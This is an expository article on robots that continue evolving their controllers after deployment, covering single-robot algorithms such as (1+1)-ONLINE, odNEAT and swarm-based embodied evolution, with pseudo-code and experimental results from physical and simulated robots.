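# Online evolution and epigenetic-style adaptation in deployed robots

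## What it means for a robot to go on evolving after deployment

In evolutionary robotics, a computer program works out the details of a robot's control system or body by making many slightly different versions, scoring them on a task, and building the next versions from those that scored best. In most of this work, the search ends before the robot goes into use. In online evolution, the search continues during the robot's working life, so its behaviour may come to differ from what its makers tested. A smaller line of research borrows from epigenetics, the biology of how cells with the same genes come to behave differently, and lets a robot change how it uses a fixed design.

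### One robot and its genome

Researchers have often used the Khepera, a robot about 6 cm across, for the task of moving around a walled arena without hitting anything. Bird, Layzell and colleagues describe the standard model in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*: it has eight infrared sensors, eight ambient-light sensors and two wheels.

The controller is the program that turns sensor readings into wheel speeds. A very simple one is a neural network with no hidden layer, which computes the speed of the left wheel as

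v_L = tanh(b_L + w_1·s_1 + w_2·s_2 + … + w_8·s_8)

where s_1 to s_8 are the infrared readings, each w is a weight that sets how strongly one sensor drives the wheel, and b_L is a constant. The tanh function squashes the result into the range from −1 (full reverse) to 1 (full ahead). The right wheel has its own eight weights and its own constant, which makes eighteen numbers in all. That list of eighteen numbers is the genome. The phenotype is what the genome produces in a given environment: the working network, and the way the robot actually moves when that network drives it.

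Fitness is the score the program uses to compare genomes. A common score for obstacle avoidance multiplies three terms: how fast the wheels turn, how straight the robot drives, and how far it stays from the nearest object. Each term rules out a way of scoring well without doing the task. Without the speed term, a robot could score very well by standing still in the middle of the floor, and without the straightness term, it could do so by spinning on the spot.

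The search begins with a population of random genomes. Each one controls the robot for a short time and receives a score. Selection then picks parents, favouring the fitter genomes. Recombination, or crossover, builds a child by copying some numbers from one parent and the rest from another, and mutation adds small random amounts to some of the child's numbers. The child replaces a weaker genome and the cycle repeats, so the robot can evolve a behaviour such as turning away from a wall without anyone programming it.

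Selection pressure is whatever makes some genomes spread more than others, including things the designer never considered. Bird, Layzell and colleagues describe how Paul Layzell, an engineer, used a genetic algorithm to set the switches on a board of transistors, looking for circuits that oscillate at a chosen frequency. Rewarding frequency and oscillation alone had failed, so he also rewarded the strength of the output, even when the output was only noise. Ten of twenty runs produced proper oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They used the circuit board's tracks as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, so they may well stop working in a different room.

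### When the search runs, and where

*Embodied, On-line, On-board Evolution for Autonomous Robotics* distinguishes offline evolution, which stops at deployment, from online evolution, which drives adaptation during the operational period without human intervention. Offline evolution has reached the market at least once, as the first version of Sony's AIBO robot dog included an evolved gait (Silva, Correia and Christensen, 2016, in *Evolutionary Robotics*).

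In the mid-1990s Dario Floreano and Francesco Mondada evolved navigation and homing on a real Khepera, but the robot had too little computing power, so a workstation did the selection and mutation. Evolving successful controllers took up to ten days of continuous running. Definitions differ on whether this was offline evolution. Silva and colleagues equate offline evolution with simulation, and online evolution with an algorithm that runs on the robots as they work. *An Algorithm for Distributed On-line, On-board Evolutionary Robotics* (Karafotias, Haasdijk and Eiben, 2011) classes any search that an outside computer directs before deployment as offline, even if a physical robot tests every candidate. It is clearer to separate when evolution runs from where it is computed. Evolution is online if it runs while the robot operates in its task environment, and onboard if the robot's own processor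 does the selection and variation. If a working robot radios its scores to a base station and receives new genomes in return, its evolution is online but not onboard.

Evolving a robot while it works changes what counts as success. An offline search can try a thousand bad controllers and keep one good one, because only the final choice is deployed. A deployed robot does its job with whatever controller it is testing, so, as Karafotias and colleagues point out, a robot that keeps trying poor ones performs poorly however good the best genome in its memory is. They also point out that scores can be inaccurate because the robot isn't returned to a starting position between trials, and a promising controller may take over just after its predecessor has driven into a corner. An experimenter with an overhead camera can measure how much floor the robot covered, but a robot on its own has only its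 onboard sensors, so a fitness function for deployment must rely on those.

### One robot's population or a shared one

Karafotias and colleagues describe two ways of organising online, onboard evolution, and a third that combines them. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2018) traces this division to a 2010 taxonomy by Eiben and others.

In an encapsulated scheme, each robot stores a whole population of genomes, uses each in turn as its controller, and needs no other robot. In a distributed scheme, each robot carries one genome, which serves as its controller, and the genomes of all the robots make up the population. When two robots meet or come within radio range, they can exchange genomes, which is called mating. A robot may later replace its own genome with a child of those it has received. In a hybrid scheme, each robot has an internal population,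 and genomes can also travel between robots. Computer scientists call this an island model, and it resembles biological populations on islands that exchange occasional migrants.

With ten robots, a distributed scheme runs one evolutionary process on a population of ten, while an encapsulated scheme runs ten separate processes, each with its own population. In the encapsulated scheme, a good genome found by one robot never helps the other nine. But the distributed scheme depends on encounters between robots, which Silva and colleagues warn may be rare in large or open environments.

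Embodied evolution, a phrase that Ficici and colleagues coined in 1999, means online evolution spread over two or more robots that exchange genomes with no central authority. It therefore includes the distributed and hybrid schemes but not the encapsulated one. Others use the phrase more loosely, for any evolution that tests its candidates on a real robot. *Embodied artificial evolution* (Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk, 2012) calls a system "weakly embodied" when what evolves is software inside an existing machine, and "strongly embodied" when physical bodies themselves come into and go out of existence. Nearly everything described so far is weakly embodied.

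### Why change a robot that already works

The usual argument for evolution after deployment is that designers cannot fully describe some environments in advance, and that others change after the robot arrives. A controller that works well in the first month can therefore be unsuitable by the sixth. Bredeche and colleagues add that robots in a group are part of one another's environment, and their interactions can be too complex to predict even when the terrain is familiar.

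The reality gap is the loss of performance when a controller developed in simulation runs on a physical robot. A simulator contains only what its programmer chose to model, which may not include wheel slip, differences between sensors of the same make, or drops in battery voltage. Evolution makes the problem worse than it would be for a hand-written program, because selection favours any genome that scores well, even if it does so by exploiting an error in the simulated physics. Silva and colleagues list several remedies. One feeds recorded readings from the real robot's sensors into the simulation. Another, the transferability approach, learns where simulation and reality disagree and steers the search away from behaviours that would fail on the real robot. In 1994, Stefano Nolfi and colleagues proposed evolving controllers in simulation, then continuing for a few generations on the hardware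 if performance dropped.

Bredeche and colleagues write that on-board adaptation "intrinsically avoids the reality gap", since the controllers keep developing in the real world. This applies to whatever evolves after deployment, but a robot that starts work with a controller from a simulator still has the gap on its first day and has to close it by trial and error.

The remaining reason is damage and wear. A robot with a bent leg or a dying motor is no longer the machine its designers tested, and a controller that can change may find a way to work with what is left. But online evolution can also add to the damage and wear, because a robot that tests bad controllers on itself bumps into things. Silva and colleagues attribute the continuing preference for offline evolution partly to speed and partly to the wear, potential damage and calibration drift that come with physical trials. Spreading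 the trials over a group, as Bredeche and colleagues suggest, reduces the time each robot spends on poor controllers. This weakens the objection for swarms, but not for a robot working alone.

### Epigenetics and plasticity

A liver cell and a nerve cell from the same person carry almost identical DNA but look and act very differently, because each uses a different selection of genes. Epigenetics, in its modern sense, is the study of what maintains such differences without altering the DNA sequence. Small chemical groups attach to the DNA, or to the proteins it winds around, and make particular genes easier or harder to read. Cells can pass these marks on when they divide. How often parents pass them to offspring varies between species, and biologists still dispute how often it happens in mammals.

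The word "epigenetic" predates its chemical meaning. In the mid-twentieth century, the embryologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a surface of branching valleys, which he called the epigenetic landscape. In *Online adaptation in robots as biological development provides phenotypic plasticity*, Braccini, Roli and Kauffman (2020) use this image to make the point that there is no simple, fixed mapping from genes to organism, because the outcome depends on how genes interact with one another and with their surroundings. Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genome to produce different phenotypes in different environments. For example, some water fleas grow protective spines or helmets when the water carries a predator's scent.

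For robots, epigenetic-style adaptation means changing how a genome is expressed without changing the genome itself. The Khepera's eighteen-number genome could stay the same while an added rule strengthens the front-sensor weights in a crowded room or turns off the weights of a failed sensor. Such a rule is called an epigenetic operator and is separate from mutation and recombination. In the robots of Braccini and colleagues, the control network stays fixed and only its connections to the sensors change. The resemblance to biology is functional and can be quite loose. Control engineers have long used gain scheduling, in which a controller switches between stored settings as conditions change. An aircraft autopilot that does this would arguably meet the definition too, so the biological label is weak evidence that a method is new.

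"Epigenetic robotics" is a different subject from epigenetic-style adaptation. From the early 2000s, researchers used the term for what most now call developmental robotics, the study of how robots might acquire skills in stages, as infants do. It draws on child psychology and does not focus on gene expression.

Evolution, learning and plasticity can all alter what a robot does, and in a report of an experiment they are easy to confuse.

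| Process | What changes | When | What later controllers inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | The genome | Between one controller and its successor | The altered genome, if selection keeps it |
| Learning | Values inside the running controller, adjusted from experience | While that controller is in charge | Nothing, unless the designer has the results written back into the genome |
| Plasticity, including epigenetic-style adaptation | How the genome is expressed | While the controller forms or runs, in response to conditions | The capacity to respond; a particular setting only if the scheme copies it along with the genome |

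In software, the designer chooses where these borders lie. Most animals cannot write what they learn into their genes, but a programmer can give a robot that ability with a line of code. When the genome is a list of network weights, as in the Khepera example, mutation and learning both adjust weights. Mutation does so without regard to whether the change helps, leaving selection to filter the results, whereas learning uses experience to decide which way to adjust.

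### Devices that change their own senses

The robots described so far keep the sensors their manufacturers fitted. In the 1950s the British cybernetician Gordon Pask built a device without that restriction. *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, by Bird and Di Paolo, describes a dish of ferrous sulphate solution with current running through small platinum electrodes. Iron threads grew between the electrodes where the current was strongest. A thread conducts better than the liquid around it, so it tended to draw more current, while a thread that carried none dissolved back into the acidic solution. The threads competed for current because the total supply was limited.

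One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer cut sections out of some threads and watched them grow back. As a harder test, they hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London and tried to get the dish to respond to the noise of the dawn traffic. The reward was extra current, which allowed the threads to grow more but did not specify their shape. In further experiments, Pask grew a network that responded to a 50 Hz tone and, with more training, could distinguish it from a 100 Hz tone. This took about half a day, according to Bird, Layzell and colleagues. He also grew networks sensitive to magnetism and to acidity. The account of the first night is less certain than the rest because it comes from a memoir Beer published in 2001, and he could not remember exactly how they had delivered the reward.

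Pask's dish had no genome and no population, so it did not evolve in the sense used for the Khepera, but it illustrates one end of a classification by Peter Cariani, a theorist of adaptive systems. A nonadaptive device has fixed sensors, fixed effectors (the parts that act on the world, such as wheels) and a fixed link between them. An adaptive computational device can change that link by learning from experience. A structurally adaptive device, such as Pask's, can build new sensors or effectors for itself. Bird, Layzell and colleagues compare changing the link to spelling new words with an existing alphabet, and building new sensors or effectors to adding letters.

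The difference matters because, as Cariani (1998) explains, a machine can only make distinctions that its sensors register, and no amount of computation can supply information missing from their readings. If the arena contained a glass panel that returned almost no infrared light, no choice of the eighteen numbers would make the Khepera avoid the panel on sight. Adding another kind of sensor could make the problem easy. A device that can choose what to sense gains a kind of independence from its designer that Cariani calls "epistemic autonomy".

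The evolving Khepera is an adaptive computational device, as are most robots that adapt online, because their hardware stays the same and only the links between its parts change. Bird, Layzell and colleagues wrote in 2003 that no robot yet had enough structural autonomy to construct its own sensors, effectors and control primitives. They counted Layzell's accidental radio as only the second experimental system, after Pask's, to make a new sensor.

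### Where the evidence comes from

Experiments on robots that change after deployment take place in three kinds of setting, which differ a good deal in what they can establish.

The easiest test to run is a simulated operating life. The algorithm runs as it would on a deployed robot, without resets or outside help, but the robot and its world are software. Karafotias and colleagues, for example, compared a distributed algorithm with an encapsulated one on groups of ten simulated e-pucks, small wheeled robots used in research and teaching. Such a test can show that a method finds good controllers under the conditions the programmer modelled, and it allows many repetitions. However, collisions do no damage, and parts do not age unless the programmer models ageing. Simulation is also an awkward test for a method recommended as an answer to the reality gap, because success in simulation does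 not show that the method works on a physical robot.

Experiments with physical robots in a laboratory arena involve real friction, noisy sensors and limited batteries. But the floor is usually flat, the obstacles are few, and a researcher is nearby to free a robot that gets stuck. Floreano and Mondada's Khepera experiments are an example.

The most demanding setting is real work in the field, where conditions are not arranged for the robot and other people depend on the result. Silva and colleagues observed in 2016 that studies of evolved robot groups had typically used simulation or small enclosed arenas. They describe one exception, in which Miguel Duarte and colleagues deployed a swarm of aquatic surface robots in an uncontrolled environment, where the robots gathered, dispersed and monitored an area of water. This field demonstration, which was not regular service, is good evidence that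 evolved behaviour can work outdoors, but it did not test whether a robot can safely go on evolving there, because the controllers had evolved in simulation before launch.

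## Evolution inside a single working robot

A robot that works alone has to use the encapsulated scheme. Each candidate controller drives the robot for a fixed time and receives a score. The program compares that score with the best so far, alters the better genome to make a new candidate, and starts the new candidate from wherever the robot is.

### A champion and a challenger

In 2009 Nicolas Bredeche, Evert Haasdijk and Gusz Eiben published an algorithm of this kind called (1+1)-ONLINE. The name comes from evolution strategies, an older family of search methods in which "1+1" means that one parent has one child and the better of the two survives. The robot therefore stores only two genomes, a champion (the best so far) and a challenger. The pseudo-code below uses the settings from *Embedded Evolutionary Robotics* (2011), in which Montanier and Bredeche tested and extended the algorithm.

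```
champion       = random genome
champion_score = 0
σ              = 1

repeat while the robot is working:

    with probability 0.2:                    # re-evaluation
        run champion without scoring it      # recovery period
        run champion and measure its score
        champion_score = the new score       # old score is lost

    otherwise:                               # new candidate
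        challenger = champion + Gaussian noise of size σ on each weight
        run challenger without scoring it    # recovery period
        run challenger and measure its score
        if challenger's score > champion_score:
            champion       = challenger
            champion_score = challenger's score
            σ = 0.01
        else:
            σ = 2σ, up to a maximum of 4
```

The number σ sets how far a challenger differs from the champion. After a challenger wins, σ drops to 0.01, so the next challengers are near copies of the new champion. Each failure doubles σ, up to a maximum of 4, which it reaches after nine failures in a row. At that maximum, a mutated weight can land almost anywhere in its allowed range of −4 to 4.

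The small steps rely on strong causality, the assumption that a small change in the genome usually makes a small change in the score, so it makes sense to look for a better genome near a good one. The large steps help the search escape a local optimum, a genome that scores higher than all its near neighbours but is far from the best possible.

This schedule is awkward for a robot with a job to do, because the champion controls the robot only in the re-evaluation slots, about one in five, and untried variants control it the rest of the time. Just after a win, the variants behave much like the champion. But if the champion is so good that no nearby variant beats it, σ rises to its maximum and the robot spends most of its time under controllers that are close to random.

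Online evolution on one robot is older than (1+1)-ONLINE and does not depend on neural networks. In 1997 Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf described an online method that uses genetic programming to evolve a miniature robot's behaviour and control it in real time. In genetic programming the genome is a computer program, and variation alters its instructions or swaps them between programs. Strong causality is a less reliable assumption here, because changing a single instruction can reverse a sensor test and make a robot that avoids walls seek them instead.

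### Unfair starts and lucky scores

Because each trial begins where the last one ended, a controller's score depends partly on where the previous controller left the robot. Suppose a good controller averages 0.6 on open floor and a mediocre one averages 0.45. If the good one starts in a corner and needs 20 of its 60 seconds to get out, it scores almost nothing during that time because it is close to the walls. Its average for the trial is then about 0.6 × 40/60 = 0.4, which is lower than the score of the mediocre controller that started on open floor.

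The recovery period in the pseudo-code reduces this unfairness. The new controller drives unscored for the first part of each trial, which gives it time to leave a bad position. Montanier and Bredeche made the recovery period as long as the scored period, so the robot was scored only half the time. Some unfairness remains because one end of a building may be more cluttered than the other, and the score doesn't include how good or bad a position each controller leaves for the next.

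Lucky scores also have a more lasting effect than unlucky ones, because a challenger that scores above its true ability may become champion, while one that scores below it disappears. If each mediocre challenger has a 5% chance of beating a better champion by luck, the chance that at least one of twenty does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Later challengers then have to beat the lucky score, which better controllers may fail to do.

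Re-evaluation corrects a champion's lucky score by running the champion again and replacing the score. If the probability of re-evaluation is 0.2 per slot, the champion gets its second test after five slots on average. In one of Montanier and Bredeche's simulated runs, a challenger became champion at trial 126, scored poorly on re-evaluation at trial 132, and soon lost its place.

Replacing the old score, instead of averaging it with the new one, favours controllers that perform consistently. A controller that scores 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half has the same average as one that always scores 0.5, but it will lose its place soon after its first bad re-evaluation. The drawback is that a good champion can lose its place to an inferior challenger after one bad trial, because its earlier scores are discarded.

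### How many candidates a battery allows

Suppose a robot's battery lasts two hours and each trial, including recovery, takes 60 seconds. The robot can then run 120 trials on one charge. If it uses one trial in five to retest champions, it has 24 trials for retesting and 96 for new candidates.

The Khepera controller described earlier has eighteen weights, so 96 candidates amount to about five per weight. Trying every combination of just one low and one high value for each weight would take 2¹⁸ = 262,144 trials, or more than 2,700 battery charges. Evolution can succeed with fewer trials because strong causality lets it build on partial successes, but 96 candidates is still a small number, and the number per weight falls quickly as the network grows. Adding a hidden layer of ten neurons between the eight sensors and two wheels raises the count to 112 weights (nine for each hidden neuron and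 eleven for each wheel, counting the constants), which is more than the number of candidates the robot can test in two hours.

Shorter trials allow more candidates but make each score less reliable. If the errors come from many independent events during a trial, such as which obstacles the robot happens to meet, the error in the average score falls with the square root of the trial's length. Compared with one-minute trials, four-minute trials would halve the error but leave only 24 new candidates per charge. Fifteen-second trials would allow 384 but double the error, and the robot would spend much of each one recovering. A trial must also be long enough for the robot to complete the task, such as crossing a room.

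Racing saves evaluation time by having the robot stop a trial early once the candidate is clearly doing badly. In *odNEAT*, Silva, Urbano and colleagues (2015) mention it among several refinements to encapsulated evolution. Another is the (μ+1)-ONLINE algorithm, which stores a population of μ genomes instead of the single champion in (1+1)-ONLINE, so one misleading score does less harm.

### When the champion cannot be beaten

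Montanier and Bredeche found that (1+1)-ONLINE can get stuck. In one simulated run, a good champion appeared at trial 180 and held its place until trial 538, surviving 64 re-evaluations. This problem had not appeared in the original tests because their simulator was noisier. Even a strong champion would eventually get a bad score there and lose its place, which reopened the search. With more reliable scores, only a better genome could replace the champion, and a random jump had little chance of finding one.

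Their remedy, (1+1)-RESTART-ONLINE, stores the champion in an archive after seven re-evaluations and starts again from a random genome. They compared the two algorithms on a small microcontroller board connected to a simulated robot in a maze, with 14 runs of 600 trials each. The original algorithm produced 1,691 champions and the restarting one 2,158. They then tested the best 628 champions in each archive from six fixed starting positions and found similar scores, so restarting produced more good controllers in the same time but did not improve their quality.

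If one slot in five is a re-evaluation, a champion reaches the limit of seven re-evaluations after about 35 slots, or about 35 minutes with 60-second trials. The robot then replaces its best controller with a random one, which suits an experimenter who wants a varied collection of controllers more than a robot that has work to do. A designer could have the robot return to the archive when the work matters, but would then need a rule for deciding when that is.

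Montanier and Bredeche also ran the restarting algorithm on a physical four-wheeled robot, built from a Bioloid kit and controlled by a microcontroller with 128 kilobytes of memory. Seven distance sensors and a constant fed two motor outputs, giving sixteen weights. Each candidate had seven seconds to recover and seven seconds of scored driving. The robot ran for 70 minutes without human help, enough for about 300 slots, and the two best controllers in its archive both steered cleanly away from walls. This was a short demonstration on an easy task, as the researchers acknowledge, but it shows that the whole process can run on very modest hardware. The robot also tested roughly fifteen new candidates per weight, about three times as many as in the two-hour example.

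### Evolving the structure of the network

In all the neural-network examples so far, the designer chooses the number of neurons and their connections, and evolution adjusts only the weights. A network that is too small may be unable to do the task, and one that is too large wastes trials. The designer of a robot for an unfamiliar environment has little basis for choosing.

NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) is an offline method that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002 to evolve a neural network's structure as well as its weights. It begins with networks that have no hidden neurons. Mutation can change a weight, connect two neurons, or insert a neuron by splitting a connection in two. The genome lists the neurons and connections. Each connection has a weight, an on/off switch and an innovation number, which records when that connection first appeared in the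 population.

Crossover requires matching the parts of two networks, but networks of different shapes have no obvious correspondence, and finding one by comparing them is computationally very hard. NEAT instead lines up the connections that have the same innovation number. It also groups similar genomes into species and divides each genome's fitness by the size of its species. A new neuron often makes a network worse until its weights adjust, and dividing fitness this way keeps large, established species from crowding out the new structure before then.

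odNEAT, the online version, uses the hybrid scheme described earlier, although a single robot can also run it alone. Hansen, Nichele and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Connectivity Between Wide Areas Through Self-Organising Robot Swarms Using Embodied Evolution*, set out the steps in pseudo-code. Each new controller begins with a fixed amount of virtual energy, a running number that rises or falls with its performance. When the energy drops below a threshold, the robot replaces the controller with a child from its population. A new controller has a maturation period during which the robot cannot replace it, so a bad start does not end its trial at once. The robot also keeps a tabu list of recent failures and rejects incoming genomes that resemble them.

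The energy rule removes a weakness of (1+1)-ONLINE by letting a controller that performs well keep running. In simulations of small groups of e-puck-like robots, Silva and colleagues compared odNEAT with two other algorithms on gathering together, avoiding obstacles and approaching a light. odNEAT performed nearly as well as rtNEAT, which relies on a central computer with access to the whole population, and outperformed a decentralised algorithm that also evolves network structure. It produced simpler networks than either algorithm, and they performed better in conditions that were absent during evolution.

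### One hour on physical robots

In *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, Silva, Correia and Christensen (2017) then tried odNEAT on hardware. They used small two-wheeled Thymio II robots, each with a Raspberry Pi computer attached, in a walled arena one metre square. Each one-hour run had 120 trials of 30 seconds, and they did five runs for each version of the experiment.

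One robot at a time did the first two tasks. Navigation used the three-part obstacle-avoidance score described earlier, averaged over the trial:

V × (1 − √Δv) × (1 − d)

where V is wheel speed, Δv is the difference in speed between the wheels, and d is the strongest reading from any proximity sensor, all scaled from 0 to 1. A trial counted as successful if it scored above 0.5. The square root punishes even slight turning: a robot at V = 0.8 with Δv = 0.04 and d = 0.2 scores 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 and only just passes. In homing, the robot had to find a target with a radius of 5 cm in the middle of the arena and stay on it for three seconds. A grey gradient on the floor let it sense the target from up to 25 cm away. The third task, aggregation, required three robots to gather in the same end zone of the arena, in either the black or the white one, and remain together for three seconds. In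 homing and aggregation every trial began with a five-second random walk, which gave the controllers more varied starting positions.

Starting from random genomes, the robots succeeded in 38.0% of navigation trials, 3.7% of homing trials and 11.5% of aggregation trials. Every run produced some working controllers within the hour, whereas earlier experiments on real hardware had often taken days. The percentages cover all the trials in the hour, so they also measure how well the robots did their job while they were evolving. If the homing robot's target had been its charging point, the robot would have reached it about four times in an hour.

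Such a low rate could also be due to chance, because a robot wandering around a small arena will sometimes cross the target, though it is less likely to stop there for three seconds by accident. Random controllers that never evolve would be the natural comparison. Silva and colleagues suggest that robots should detect when they need to start learning again, instead of trying new controllers continuously.

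### How much to train beforehand

A robot can start with trained genomes instead of random ones. In 2006 Walker, Garrett and Wilson presented the choice as a balance between initial training and lifelong adaptation. More training can prevent many bad trials at work, but it also commits the robot to the conditions of its training environment.

Silva and colleagues measured this in the Thymio experiments for one kind of training, evolution in a simulator. They evolved controllers in three simulators that differed only in how they modelled the sensors. The first gave perfect readings, the second added random noise of up to 5%, and the third used samples recorded from the real robots' sensors. The best controller from each simulator then served as the starting point for an hour of evolution on the physical robots. The table gives the mean percentage of successful trials and the standard deviation.

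| Starting point | Navigation | Homing | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random genomes | 38.0 ± 16.1 | 3.7 ± 0.7 | 11.5 ± 4.0 |
| Simulator with perfect sensors | 9.5 ± 9.0 | 6.3 ± 2.0 | 14.8 ± 11.2 |
| Simulator with added noise | 6.5 ± 12.3 | 3.8 ± 2.9 | 8.7 ± 5.3 |
| Simulator with recorded sensor data | 85.8 ± 3.6 | 4.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 3.2 |

In navigation, training in the simulator that used recorded sensor data more than doubled the success rate, while training in the other two simulators gave worse results than no training. Silva and colleagues attribute the worse results to a badly matched starting controller, which draws the search into a region with few good solutions that it can't escape within an hour. A designer who can't tell how accurate a simulator is may therefore do better to start from random genomes.

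But the other two tasks, homing and aggregation, do not support a general rule. None of their differences was statistically significant, so even the most realistic simulator gave no measurable advantage, though with only five runs per condition the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Silva and colleagues conclude from the homing result that finishing evolution on the real robot is worthwhile even when the simulated solution transfers badly. That is reasonable for homing, where every starting point led to some working controllers, but the navigation results show that recovery from a poor start can be slow.

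### New tasks and weakened motors

Silva and colleagues also tested whether the robots could adapt to a change after an hour of evolution. They took the fittest group of three from the aggregation runs and let it evolve for a second hour under new conditions. In one version, the robots had to gather in the centre of the arena, which had not been rewarded before. They succeeded in 11.7% of trials, almost the same rate as in the original task.

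In the other version, software limited one wheel to between 50% and 75% of its top speed, imitating a failing motor. The success rate was 3.0% with one faulty robot in the group, 11.3% with two and 14.7% with three. The group did worst with only one faulty robot because the robots were exchanging genomes. The two healthy robots kept sending controllers that suited healthy wheels but made the damaged robot drive in circles, so it had to find a solution by itself. When more robots were faulty, evolution explored behaviours further from the original ones, and more of them worked.

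These results show that an evolving group can still find working controllers after a fault or a change of task, but not how much of that success came from the second hour of evolution. The researchers compared the second hour with the first, which began from random genomes, while the second began with the best group they had. A fairer test would give the same faults to an identical group whose controllers stay fixed.

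Silva and colleagues also removed parts of odNEAT to see which ones mattered, again using aggregation. The full algorithm succeeded in 11.5% of trials. Without species and fitness sharing the rate was 5.7%, and without crossover it was 3.2%. When each robot could store only one genome, which makes odNEAT close to (1+1)-ONLINE, the rate was 1.5%. They did not repeat this on the single-robot tasks, so it is unclear how much a robot working alone gains from the more elaborate algorithm.

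When the three robots kept their full populations but could not exchange genomes, they succeeded in 2.5% of trials. The rate is this low partly because the task requires all three robots to have good controllers at the same time. If the robots' successes were independent, a group rate of 2.5% would mean that each robot had a suitable controller about 29% of the time, compared with about 49% for the 11.5% group rate with genome exchange. Even by this rough estimate, isolated robots had suitable controllers much less often.

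## Evolution shared among a group of robots

In the Thymio experiments, robots that exchanged genomes succeeded more often than robots that kept to their own populations. A group can also search faster. In 1996 Maja Mataric and Dave Cliff estimated that one physical robot would need about five years to evolve a population of 100 genomes for 100 generations. They assumed a 15-second trial for every combination of five variables with four values each, or 1,024 trials per genome. Watson, Ficici and Pollack replied in *Embodied Evolution* (2002) that 100 robots working at the same time would need 18 days.

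Sharing the search also changes what evolution favours. A genome on a single robot survives by scoring well, but in a group it also has to spread to other robots. A genome that makes its robot drive to where other robots are gathered may therefore spread further than one that makes its robot do its task.

### The loop that each robot runs

Bredeche and colleagues give a general version of embodied evolution as a loop that every robot runs for itself. In simplified form it looks like this:

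```
genome = random, or evolved beforehand
score  = 0
store  = empty

repeat while the robot is working:

    read the sensors and drive the wheels       # act
    update the score of the current genome      # score

    if another robot is in range:               # exchange
        send genome and score
        add the other robot's genome to store

    if the current genome's time is up:
        parents = choose from store             # select
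        genome  = mutated mix of the parents    # vary and replace
        score   = 0
```

The score may count items collected, collisions or visits to a target, and some algorithms leave it out altogether.

Many robots broadcast their genome continuously over a short range, and any robot that comes close enough stores it. The exchange can be one-way. In some schemes, a robot stops working for a while and only collects genomes from robots that are still active.

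Depending on the algorithm, a robot may replace its current genome after a fixed period, when the genome's virtual energy runs out, or when a promising genome arrives from another robot. It chooses parents from its stored genomes, usually favouring those with high scores, and runs their child as the new controller. In a distributed scheme, the old genome is then lost unless another robot has a copy. Robots replace their genomes at different times because they have no shared clock.

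An ordinary evolutionary algorithm selects twice, when it chooses parents and when it discards genomes. In a group of robots, movement adds a third form of selection, because a genome that never comes within range of another robot cannot become a parent, however good its score. Whether a robot meets others depends largely on its own behaviour, so evolution can improve its ability to meet them as well as its performance on the task.

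A group of robots is less vulnerable to lucky scores than a lone robot with a single champion, because near copies of a successful genome usually run on several robots at once, each starting from a different place. One lucky trial may spread a poor genome to a few neighbours, but its near copies must then do well in their own trials to spread further.

### Eight robots and a lamp

Ficici, Watson and Pollack first reported embodied evolution on physical robots in 1999, and their 2002 paper gives a fuller account. They built eight robots, each 12 cm across, from plastic food containers, Lego motors and small microcontrollers. The robots operated in a pen of 130 by 200 cm with a lamp in the middle, and their task was to reach the lamp as often as possible. When a robot arrived, a signal from above the lamp triggered a built-in routine that sent it to a random place at the edge of the pen to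 start again. Another built-in routine turned a stuck robot by a random amount. Steel strips in the floor supplied power, so the experiment didn't have to stop to recharge batteries.

The controller was even simpler than the Khepera's. It reduced the readings from two light sensors to one bit, which was 1 if the left sensor was brighter and 0 otherwise. That bit and a constant drove the two motors through four weights. Each weight was a whole number from −8 to 7, which gives 16⁴ = 65,536 possible genomes.

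The robots exchanged one weight at a time, using the Probabilistic Gene Transfer Algorithm. Each robot had a virtual energy level between 10 and 255, separate from its electrical power. Reaching the lamp added 127, and each broadcast subtracted 1. The chance that a robot would broadcast at any moment was roughly its energy divided by 255. Each message contained one of the robot's four weights, picked at random and sometimes raised or lowered by 1. A robot that received the message might replace its own weight with the new one, but the more energy it had, the less likely it was to do so.

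Suppose one robot has an energy of 204 and its neighbour has 51. The stronger robot broadcasts at 80% of its opportunities and the weaker one accepts 80% of what it receives, so a weight passes from strong to weak with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The reverse probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so weights move from the stronger robot to the weaker one sixteen times as often as in the other direction, although neither robot has access to the other's energy level. A lost message does no harm because the sender doesn't wait for a reply.

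A robot kept its energy when its weights changed, so its energy level reflected how well it had done recently under several controllers, rather than how good the current one was. Watson and colleagues argue that keeping the energy can shorten evaluation, since a child usually resembles its parent. But it also lets a bad new controller keep broadcasting with energy its predecessor gained.

The robots began in a tight cluster with all their weights at zero, so none of them moved until mutated weights had spread to neighbours. Within 20 minutes the group was reaching the lamp about four times a minute. During the 140-minute run, it overtook a group that used the best weights the researchers could tune by hand. The evolved controllers were probably better, but with six runs of each kind, the researchers' statistical test put the probability at 0.935, a little short of the customary 0.95.

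The hand-tuned controller steered left or right towards the brighter side and took a fairly direct path. The robots read their light sensors so seldom that a fast robot would overshoot before it could correct its course, so the designers had to run the motors below top speed. Many of the evolved robots drove faster and in loops, always turning the same way and changing the radius with the light. Watson and colleagues think the higher speed may explain the difference in performance. They also suggest that looping may be better for getting past walls and other robots, or may work better given small differences between the robots' parts, but they did not test these explanations against one another.

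The experiment showed that evolution can work on physical robots without a central computer, but under conditions that a working group may lack. The pen was small enough for the robots to keep meeting, and the lamp drew successful robots to the same spot, so robots that did the task well were probably also better placed to spread their genomes. Watson and colleagues warn that pressure to stay near other robots may interfere with the task.

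### Evolution with no score

Bredeche and Montanier (2010), in *Environment-driven Embodied Evolution in a Population of Autonomous Agents*, removed the score altogether. They had in mind environments so unfamiliar that a designer could not say in advance what a robot should do to survive there. Their algorithm, mEDEA (a minimal version of "environment-driven distributed evolutionary adaptation"), works as follows:

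```
genome   = random
received = empty list

repeat for ever:

    for each of 400 steps:
        if the robot has energy and a genome:
            drive the robot using genome
            broadcast genome to robots in range
        add incoming genomes to received

    delete genome
    if received is not empty:
        genome = random choice from received, with small mutations
    empty received
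```

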